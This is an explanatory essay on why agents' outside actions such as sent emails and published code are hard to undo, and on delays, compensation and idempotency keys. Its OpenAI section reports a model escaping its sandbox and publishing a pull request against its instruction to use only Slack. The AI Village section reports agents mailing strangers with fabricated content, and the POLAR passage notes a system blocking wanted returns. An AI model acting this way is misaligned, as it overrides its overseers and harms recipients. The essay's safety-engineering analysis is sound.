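The engineer can restore last night's code and database because her company controls the machines that store them. The 200 emails about the new version are now on her customers' machines, which she cannot access.

### From the agent to the reader

When the agent sends an email, its tool call passes the text and the address to the company's mail service, which puts the message in a queue. While it waits there, an administrator can delete it, and the customer will never receive it. The wait usually lasts a few seconds, or longer if the customer's mail server is down.

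The mail service then finds the server that handles the customer's mail and connects to it. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008) defines SMTP, the standard both servers follow to pass email between them. The sending server names the sender and the recipient, transmits the text and marks the end with a line containing only a full stop. Up to that point it can cancel with a reset command. If the receiving server then replies "250 OK", it takes responsibility for the message and must either deliver it or report that it couldn't. It mustn't lose the message for a trivial reason such as a later crash.

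SMTP has no command for withdrawing a message once the receiving server has acknowledged its text. Its commands let a server introduce itself, send mail, check an address, ask for help and close the connection. A reset has no effect by then, and breaking the connection cancels only a transfer still in progress.

A withdrawal command would also be risky. Klensin warns that even fairly casual users can make a message appear to come from somebody else, because SMTP doesn't reliably establish who the sender is. If servers deleted mail whenever the apparent sender asked, a forger could delete other people's mail.

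The number of copies grows from there. The first server may relay the message to another one, the customer's phone and laptop may each download it, and her company may back up its mailboxes every night.

The audit log should record when the customer's server accepted each message, as well as when the company's own mail service did, because the engineer could no longer stop the message once the customer's server had accepted it.

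### Undo Send and message recall

Gmail shows an "Undo" button for a short time after the user clicks Send. Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* explains that Gmail doesn't send the message until that time is over, so "delay send" would be a better name. The user can set the wait to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*.

Gmail's thirty-second delay gives someone who spots a wrong address as she clicks enough time to cancel, but it doesn't help the engineer, who is asleep. The delay is also part of Gmail's own interface, so a script that passes messages directly to a mail server doesn't get it.

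According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, Outlook's recall feature tries for up to 24 hours to delete a delivered message from each recipient's mailbox. By default this includes messages people have already read, although the dialog in Outlook still mentions only unread ones. It does not delete copies that a recipient has forwarded manually. Microsoft gives an average success rate of over 90%, compared with 40% for the older version, but these are the company's own figures and cover only mail within one organisation.

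Until this summer, recall didn't work across organisations. In July, Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that it would, with the rollout due to finish by early September. Cross-organisation recall fails unless the receiving organisation has switched the feature on and added the sender's organisation to a list. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) points out that messages to Gmail or Proton addresses can't be recalled.

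Even if the engineer's company uses Microsoft's service, she can recall an email only from customers who also use it and have agreed in advance to let her company delete their mail. Few customers are likely to have given a software supplier that permission.

Recall rolls back a message only within Microsoft's own system, which holds both the sender's and the recipient's mailboxes. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) warns that the recipient may have read or printed the message before a successful recall. If the recipient's mailbox is under a legal hold, the service also keeps a copy for any later investigation.

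### Output that the outside world has seen

Computer scientists studied this problem long before there were AI agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) considers programs that exchange messages and save snapshots of their own state. Suppose program A sends a message to program B, then crashes and restarts from a snapshot taken before it sent the message. B now has a message that A has no record of sending. To make the two agree, B has to return to a state from before it received the message. If B has since sent a message to program C, C may have to go back too. In the worst case, every program starts again from the beginning, which the survey calls the domino effect.

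A company can force its own programs to return to an earlier state, but it can't do that to a customer. The survey calls everything that can't be rolled back the "outside world". Its examples are a printer, which can't undo a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover money it has paid out.

Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it has to make sure that no later failure will erase the state the output depends on. This is called the output commit problem. If the engineer's agent changes a customer's plan in the database and emails her about it, the new record must be in safe storage before the email goes out. Otherwise a crash could restore the old plan after the customer has been told about the new one. This precaution delays each output.

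The survey deals with programs that stop when they fail. An agent that puts the wrong price into 200 emails keeps running, and the ordinary precaution would let all 200 through if its faulty state has been safely stored. An unattended agent needs a stricter rule that holds each message until someone has checked and accepted the work it describes. For the engineer, this means holding the emails until the database change has passed review, even if the emails themselves contain no mistakes.

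### Gray's real actions

Jim Gray, who helped develop the theory of database transactions, drew a related distinction two decades before the survey. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts actions by whether a system has to undo them and whether it can. The examples below come from the engineer's run.

| Gray's term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Nobody needs to undo it | The agent writes a temporary file |
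| Protected | The system can undo it, and must do so if the transaction fails | The agent changes a price in a transaction that hasn't committed yet |
| Real | Nobody can undo it once it is done | A customer's server accepts an email |

Gray's examples of real actions were operations on cash dispensers and aircraft wings. In a later interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, he added drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile.

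He counted ordinary message operations as protected, which seems to contradict the last row of the table. He probably did so because a database system can hold a message back until the rest of the transaction has succeeded. An email in the company's own queue is likewise still protected. It becomes real when the customer's server replies "250 OK".

A real action may be reversible if compensation is good enough. Gray notes that if a bank underpays somebody, it can run another transaction to pay the difference.

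### An email store that could be rewound

In *Undo for Operators* (2003), Aaron Brown and David Patterson tested how far an operator can roll back a mail system. They built an email store that recorded users' requests, such as delivering a message, reading it or moving it to a folder. After a mistake, the operator could rewind the whole store to an earlier snapshot, repair the fault and replay the recorded requests.

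If a badly configured filter deleted good mail for six hours, an ordinary restore would bring back the old mailboxes but lose everything that had happened since. Brown and Patterson's system could redeliver the six hours of mail through the corrected filter and then repeat the changes users had made to their folders. It slowed the mail service only slightly, and a single disk could hold days or weeks of recorded requests.

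A replay could also contradict what people had already seen. If the operator's repair was a better virus filter, a message that somebody had already read might be gone after the replay. The system could rewind the mailbox but could not undo the reading, so it looked for such differences and compensated for them, for example by leaving the user a message that explained the change.

Microsoft's email recall service at first deleted messages silently, which sometimes confused recipients who had already seen them, according to Microsoft (2024). The company then added optional notifications, but these can draw attention to a message that the recipient had barely noticed.

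### The copy, the knowledge and what the recipient did next

Deleting an email removes only one copy. The recipient may still know what it said and may have acted on it. How much each of these problems matters depends on the email's content, as three hypothetical mistakes by the engineer's agent show.

| What the agent emailed to the wrong person | The copy | The knowledge | What the recipient may have done |
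|---|---|---|---|
| A working password | Harmless once the company changes the password | Useless after the change | Logged in before the change |
| A customer's medical diagnosis | Can spread further until someone deletes it | Stays true, and nobody can replace it | Told other people |
| A false claim that a customer committed fraud | Can circulate without the correction | A correction may change it | Cancelled a contract with the customer |

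The password is the easiest to deal with because the company controls what it opens. The engineer has changed it, so the one in the email no longer works, but she still has to check whether anyone used it before then. If someone did, they may have copied customer records, and changing the password won't get those back.

Disclosing the diagnosis has no such remedy. The company can ask the recipient to delete the email and keep quiet, and a decent person probably will, but the customer now has to rely on a stranger's discretion. Even a successful recall undoes the disclosure only if the recipient hadn't read the message.

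The false accusation falls in between. Because the claim is untrue, evidence can contradict it, which isn't possible with a real diagnosis. But psychologists have found that a false claim often continues to influence people after they accept that it was false, which they call the continued influence effect. A correction may also never reach someone who heard the accusation second-hand. If the recipient has already cancelled a contract, changing her mind won't necessarily restore it.

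Both the knowledge and its consequences spread while the mistake goes unnoticed. For a rough illustration, suppose that half of the remaining unread emails are opened every two hours. The share opened after *t* hours is then

$$1 - 2^{-t/2}$$

After half an hour, customers have opened about 16% of the emails, or 32 of the 200. After seven hours they have opened about 91%, or 182. Emails sent at one in the morning may stay unread until customers wake up, so an engineer who checks at six may find fewer opened than the formula predicts. But software may read mail at any hour. A customer's support system may open a ticket automatically, and an agent at another company may act on the message within a minute.

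### The AI Village emails

An unwanted email can bother people even if it contains no secrets or accusations. On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, received a long thank-you message from an agent he had never heard of. He responded with a furious public post. The agent belonged to AI Village, an experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, which had given its agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness.

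The software developer Simon Willison traced the message and found earlier problems of the same kind. By Sage's own account, agents in the experiment had already sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most contained factual errors or made-up information. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so they bothered fewer people.

This is a single experiment, which Sage runs in public partly to see what agents will do, so it is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use send unwanted mail. It does show a harm that is hard to compensate for. Pike's complaint was that the message existed at all, and an emailed apology from the agent would have been another unrequested message. Sage later told its agents not to send unsolicited email, which is weaker protection than an approval gate.

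### OpenAI's pull request

Like a sent email, published code can't always be rolled back. One example is the code that a long-running internal model at OpenAI published after spending an hour getting out of its sandbox.

The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each step. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to open a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code, on the public site GitHub.

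OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. OpenAI lists six later record submissions that cite it, which cut the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same benchmark. Claude found the OpenAI agent's pull request, built on the discovery and credited it.

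Git can restore a project's files, but it could not take back an idea that had already spread. Closing a pull request on GitHub rejects the proposal but normally leaves the page, including the copy, readable. Deleting the page would have stopped new readers from finding the method there, but would not have affected the participants who already knew it.

The harm seems to have been small, and the other participants benefited. But if OpenAI had wanted to keep the method for its own products, it would have lost that chance permanently.

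Some emails are easier to take back than published code. An administrator can delete an email that is still in the company's queue, and a recall can remove one that a colleague hasn't opened. If an agent publishes a password in a public code repository, programs that search for exposed passwords may copy it within minutes, and removing the commit won't make the password safe.

Before deciding which actions need an approval gate, the engineer should therefore work out who will be able to see the result and whether her company controls their copies. An agent uses the same git command to push to a private repository as to a public one. The push to the company's private repository is easy to undo, but the public push, like a sent email, may leave copies that the company can't delete.

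## Delaying, correcting and safely repeating outside actions

The engineer can't unsend the 200 emails, but she could have held them until somebody checked them, she may be able to repair some of the harm, and she can stop the agent from sending them twice. Which of these matters most depends on what it would take to undo an action, and several researchers have tried to sort agents' actions on that basis.

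### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose four classes. The examples here come from the engineer's run.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | The agent reads a file |
| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | It creates a file, which it can delete |
| Compensable | No exact undo exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable result | It rents a machine, which it can give back after paying for the hours used |
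| Irreversible | No repair exists, or the repair costs too much | It deletes the only copy of a customer's records |

The paper calls the first class "idempotent", which normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to $25 is idempotent in that sense, but it can change the price.

Zhai and colleagues argue that an agent can adapt to new instructions only as far as it can undo its earlier actions. If the user changes her mind during a run, reversible actions are easy to undo, compensable ones carry a penalty that even a better planner can't avoid, and irreversible ones may make the new request impossible to satisfy in full. This follows from how the three types of action are defined, so it is only as reliable as the labels given to each action.

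The paper also rates each task by the share of its tools that have no effect or a reversible one. That share can mislead because it doesn't account for how often each tool is used. An agent with nine file tools and one email tool scores 0.9 whether it sends one email or 200.

In the paper's experiments, a simulated user changed an instruction after the agent had acted on it, for example from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The proposed method goes back to just before the first action that conflicts with the new instruction and can't be exactly undone, repairs what it has to and continues from there. It discarded an average of 0.78 finished actions per run, compared with 11.4 for a full restart, and the results were about equally good. However, it used more tokens, about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000 for a restart. The tools were also simulated, so no real recipient had to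 decide whether a correction was good enough.

### Does a correction repair an email?

Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but Tallam uses it as an example of a side effect that nobody can compensate. They disagree partly because they define compensation differently. Tallam expects it to restore the outside world to its earlier state, whereas Zhai and colleagues require only an acceptable state.

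Tallam's design requires a policy to explicitly authorise any non-compensable action. If the engineer's software follows that rule and labels email non-compensable, it needs explicit permission before sending the 200 messages. Labelling email compensable would let it send them at one in the morning, on the assumption that somebody can correct them later.

Neither label suits every email. Suppose the 200 emails offer an upgrade at $20 a month when the price should be $25, and 30 customers accept before the correction arrives. If the company honours the lower price for a year, the mistake costs 30 × $5 × 12 = $1,800. That loss is limited, and the company can pay it. But if an email disclosed another customer's medical diagnosis, no correction or payment could repair the harm. An automatic system that can't tell these two kinds of email apart should use the stricter label for both.

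Tallam also proposes that permission for an action should cover the step that compensates for it if the conditions for the action stop holding. This is sensible for a refund, where the amount is known. It is riskier for an email correcting a wrong price, because the agent that made the mistake may also write the correction and could give customers a second wrong price. A person should approve the correction even if nobody had to approve the original email.

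### Declaring the class in advance

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five levels, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). The extra level, R3, is for actions that are hard to recover from, for instance because recovery needs another person's help. They suggest that an agent act freely at R0, act and then notify someone at R1 (restorable), ask before most actions at R2 (compensable) and R3, and never take an R4 action on its own authority.

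Waghmare and Sufi agree with Tallam about email. They rate deliberately sending content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message later, so all 200 emails would need approval. But if a tool changes something and a notification goes out as a side effect, the level depends only on whether the change can be undone. Moving a meeting could therefore count as restorable even though the calendar emails every guest. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

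Of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, 115 (21%) were labelled R4, meaning irreversible. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Both figures can be true because an agent may have an irreversible tool and hardly ever use it.

The labels are drafts made with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were stricter. Some differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider would see the change. The correct level can also depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. In one test, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

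So far there is little sign that such levels reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes. In other recordings, their rules would have stopped all 29 of the attack actions Waghmare and Sufi could identify, while the simple rule would have stopped 18. The 11 extra actions were all caught because the rules treat web requests as a possible way to leak data.

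### Sagas

Compensation gets more complicated when an agent has taken several actions that depend on each other. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to handle this, called a saga, for database jobs that take too long to run as one transaction. Long transactions can slow a system badly or force other work to roll back with them, as Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues explain in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026). A saga splits the job into short transactions and gives each one a step to repair its effects.

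If *T₁* is the first step and *C₁* its repair, and the job fails after *k* completed steps, the full sequence is

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k, C_k, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

Suppose an agent is organising a training day for customers:

| Step | Action | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a room | Cancel the booking |
| 2 | Pay the $400 fee | Request a refund |
| 3 | Email the notice to customers | Email a cancellation |

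If the mail service rejects the notice, the software requests the refund and then cancels the room. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. If it cancelled the room first, the venue might have no booking to match to the refund.

A repair can also fail. If the venue's refund system is down, the company has paid for a training day that no customer knows about. The software has to keep retrying the refund and eventually hand the problem to a person.

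Other people may also have acted in the meantime. Another group may have found the room taken and gone elsewhere, and cancelling the booking won't bring them back. A repair can also destroy someone else's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but deleted the new row too. A safer repair first checks whether anything has changed since the original action, and stops if it has.

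The notice is the hardest of the three to correct. If the room becomes unavailable after the notice goes out, some customers may already have bought train tickets. The agent should therefore send the notice last, once every step that could fail has succeeded.

That order doesn't help if the notice contains the wrong date. The room, the payment and the email all go through, so the software detects no failure and runs no repairs. The same is true of the wrong price in the engineer's emails. A saga needs a separate check to detect such mistakes, because a customer's complaint may come hours after the run has ended.

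### Agent systems that undo their own work

Few agent systems can undo anything. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that only 27 exposed any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Those 27 include systems that only restore an agent's own memory or compensate for a half-finished task, so even fewer can undo effects on the outside world.

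Writing a saga for an agent is difficult because the agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a programmer would have to anticipate every possible sequence. SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, has a model plan the whole job beforehand, including the repairs. If something unexpected happens, the model makes a new plan.

Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, doesn't need a plan. It records each tool call as the agent makes it. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it repairs the effects of all the completed calls in reverse order. Developers can specify which tool repairs the effects of another, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Otherwise, a model proposes the pairs.

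On simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded at least 97% of the time, while an ordinary agent succeeded 82%, 90% and 45% of the time, respectively. Success includes correctly declining a task and leaving nothing half done.

Perera and colleagues then added three harder tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In one, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. Across the three tasks, RAC succeeded in eight of nine attempts, SagaLLM in four, and an ordinary agent with written instructions to clean up after itself in three. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, RAC and the agent with written instructions each succeeded in six of nine, and every system failed the three-flight task every time. Nine attempts are too few to rank the systems. Perera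 and colleagues also had to modify SagaLLM for the comparison because the published code didn't run properly for them.

Compensations need their own cap because an agent can carry them out far more often than necessary. In a simulation without the usual limits, SagaLLM got stuck making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. This only wasted tokens, but with real customers each one could have cancelled an order or sent an apology for something that never happened.

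A more basic problem with email is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no repair for it. Perera and colleagues chose this default because raising an error for every missing repair would interrupt harmless actions, such as printing text to the screen. But if nobody has specified a repair for sending email and the model can't generate one, RAC will skip the 200 messages during a rollback. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat any unknown action as irreversible, which is safer on an unattended run.

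In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) test a system that checks whether a proposed call can be undone before letting it run. The system searches a handwritten description of the available tools for a sequence that would undo the call, and blocks the call if no sequence scores high enough. They tested it with six models on the same three kinds of simulated customer service. POLAR improved the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type, including four of the six on airline tasks. It often did worse with stronger models and on the shop tasks, where it blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted.

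The improvement may not come from searching for repairs. In a separate test on the airline tasks, a version that could find almost no repairs, and so refused nearly every change, gained 0.087 points, about as much as the full system's 0.080. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show whether POLAR prevented any harm. POLAR gives any action with an external side effect a score of zero, so it could well refuse all 200 emails, including the correct ones.

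Kang and colleagues also describe STRATUS, which Chen and colleagues (2026) built for operating cloud systems. It groups changes into short transactions, takes a snapshot for each and keeps a list of the actions. A separate undo agent reverses the actions if a severity measure does not hold steady. This approach should suit cloud systems better than email, because the company usually controls the machines it would have to restore.

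The tests of RAC, POLAR and the method by Zhai and colleagues all used simulated services. Waghmare and Sufi used real files and databases, but on their own machines, where no outsider could see them. These experiments can show whether the software runs the right repair, but not whether a real customer or seller would accept it.

### Holding the emails in an outbox

Since repairs are unreliable, Zhai and colleagues recommend changing the agent's tools, for example by postponing irreversible steps. An outbox does this for email. The email tool puts each message in a queue on the company's systems, and a separate program that the agent can't control sends it later. Until then, the company can edit or delete the message.

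The queue works best in the same database as the customer records. The agent can then change a customer's plan and queue the email about it in one transaction, so the email can't go out unless the change is saved.

The program can release the emails after a waiting period or after a review. A waiting period helps only if a person or software checks the emails before it ends. The engineer's emails are ready at 1:04 a.m., so with a two-hour wait they leave at 3:04, while she is asleep. In that time, software could check every price against the official price list and every address against the list of affected customers. Mistakes that take human judgment to catch would still get through, so the waiting period should run only during working hours, or the emails should wait for her approval.

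| Plan | First ten emails | Other 190 | What could catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send at once | 1:04 | 1:04 | Nothing |
| Wait two hours | 3:04 | 3:04 | Automatic checks |
| Hold for review | 8:06 | 8:06 | Automatic checks and the engineer |
| Review, then send ten first | 8:06 | 10:06 | Both of these, and the first ten customers |

Holding the emails for review delays them by about seven hours. Nearby customers may hardly notice, because most of them are asleep for much of that time. But Singapore is eight hours ahead of UTC, so a customer there would get her email just after four in the afternoon instead of just after nine in the morning, and lose most of a working day. The delay is much more harmful if the email warns of an outage at six UTC, because it would arrive after the outage began. Urgent messages need a different arrangement, such as a fixed text that the engineer approves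 before she goes home.

### Sending ten before the other 190

A review can miss mistakes that customers would spot immediately, such as a link that works only inside the company's network. If the program sends ten of 200 emails and then waits, replies and bounced messages can reveal a problem before it sends the rest.

Suppose all 200 emails contain the same mistake, and each customer has a 10% chance of reporting it within two hours (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of the first ten does so is

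$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

With a 65% chance of stopping at ten emails and a 35% chance of sending all 200, the expected number of faulty emails falls from 200 to about 76. A longer wait would catch more mistakes but further delay the other 190.

Every batch incurs the two-hour wait, even when nothing is wrong. If 5% of batches still contain such a mistake after review, sending ten emails first prevents about six faulty emails per batch on average, but delays emails to 190 customers. This is worth doing if one faulty email does more harm than delaying about 31 emails by two hours, which is probably true of a wrong price but not of a typing error.

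A small first group often misses rare mistakes. If only two of the 200 emails are wrong, ten chosen at random have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. The engineer can improve those odds by choosing customers with different plans, languages and currencies. She should also send one message to her own address before any customer gets one, since a mistake there harms nobody.

An agent can take other outside actions in stages too. If it has 50 suppliers to pay, it can pay the smallest invoice first and check that the money reached the right account. It can't split a single large payment this way unless the supplier agrees, so a waiting period or an approval gate suits such a payment better.

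### When a restored agent repeats itself

Rollback can make an agent repeat outside actions. Suppose the agent sends its emails directly, with no outbox. The software takes a snapshot at 1:00, and by 2:00 the agent has sent 120 of the 200 emails. Then the machine crashes, and the software restores the agent from the snapshot. The agent's context has no record of the 120 emails, so the agent starts again with the first customer. An agent paying invoices could pay 120 of them twice in the same way.

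An outbox doesn't prevent this by itself, because if the engineer restores the database to an earlier state, the restored queue may list already sent emails as waiting. The record of completed outside actions therefore has to survive the rollback, just as the audit log does. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence that keeps such a record of irreversible effects and uses it to restrict what a restored agent can retry.

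The usual protection against accidentally repeating an action is a unique request key, often called an idempotency key. The software assigns a key to each intended action and sends the key with the request. The receiving service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of repeating the action.

The key has to stay the same across attempts. For the email to customer 3107, it could combine the run number, the name of the notice and the customer number, as in `2217-plan-change-3107`. A new random key for each attempt would make every retry look like a new request. A digest of the text is also unreliable for an agent, because a restored model may write the same notice in slightly different words. A key made only from the customer number would block a later correction to the same customer. The correction needs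 a different notice name, and the original name must stay reserved for the original notice.

Requests that correct an earlier action also need idempotency keys. If the software requests the $400 refund for the training room without one, gets no answer and tries again, the venue could pay it twice.

Within its own systems, the company can enforce the keys without anyone's help. The outbox can simply refuse a second message with a key it already holds. The difficulty starts when a request leaves the company. The sending program would normally work in this order:

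1. Record that it is about to send the message.
2. Send it.
3. Record that it has sent it.

The message has not been sent if the program crashes after the first step, but it has if the crash comes after the second. The company's record looks the same in both cases, so only the receiving service's records can show whether the message was sent. If that service accepts request keys, the program can safely resend the request with the same key. If it doesn't but can look up past requests, the program should check for the original request before retrying.

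If the service offers neither, the program has to risk either sending a message twice or not sending it at all. For a notice about a plan change, a second copy is usually the smaller problem. For a payment, it is better to mark the result as unknown and have a person check the bank account in the morning.

Email has this gap at its last stage. The company's mail service may accept request keys from the agent, but it still has to pass each message to the customer's server. If the connection breaks after that server accepts the message but before its "250 OK" arrives, the mail service will normally send the message again. SMTP gives it no way to check whether the first attempt succeeded, so a customer may occasionally get two copies.

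A long run can also outlast the keys that services use to recognize repeated requests. Some services delete these keys after a day or so, and an agent that restarts from a three-day-old snapshot could repeat a payment whose key is gone. The software should check the company's own record first and use the service's key check as a second safeguard.

In the engineer's case, the restored agent can safely work through all 200 customers again if the mail service still has the keys. The service will find 120 keys in its records and send only the remaining 80 emails.
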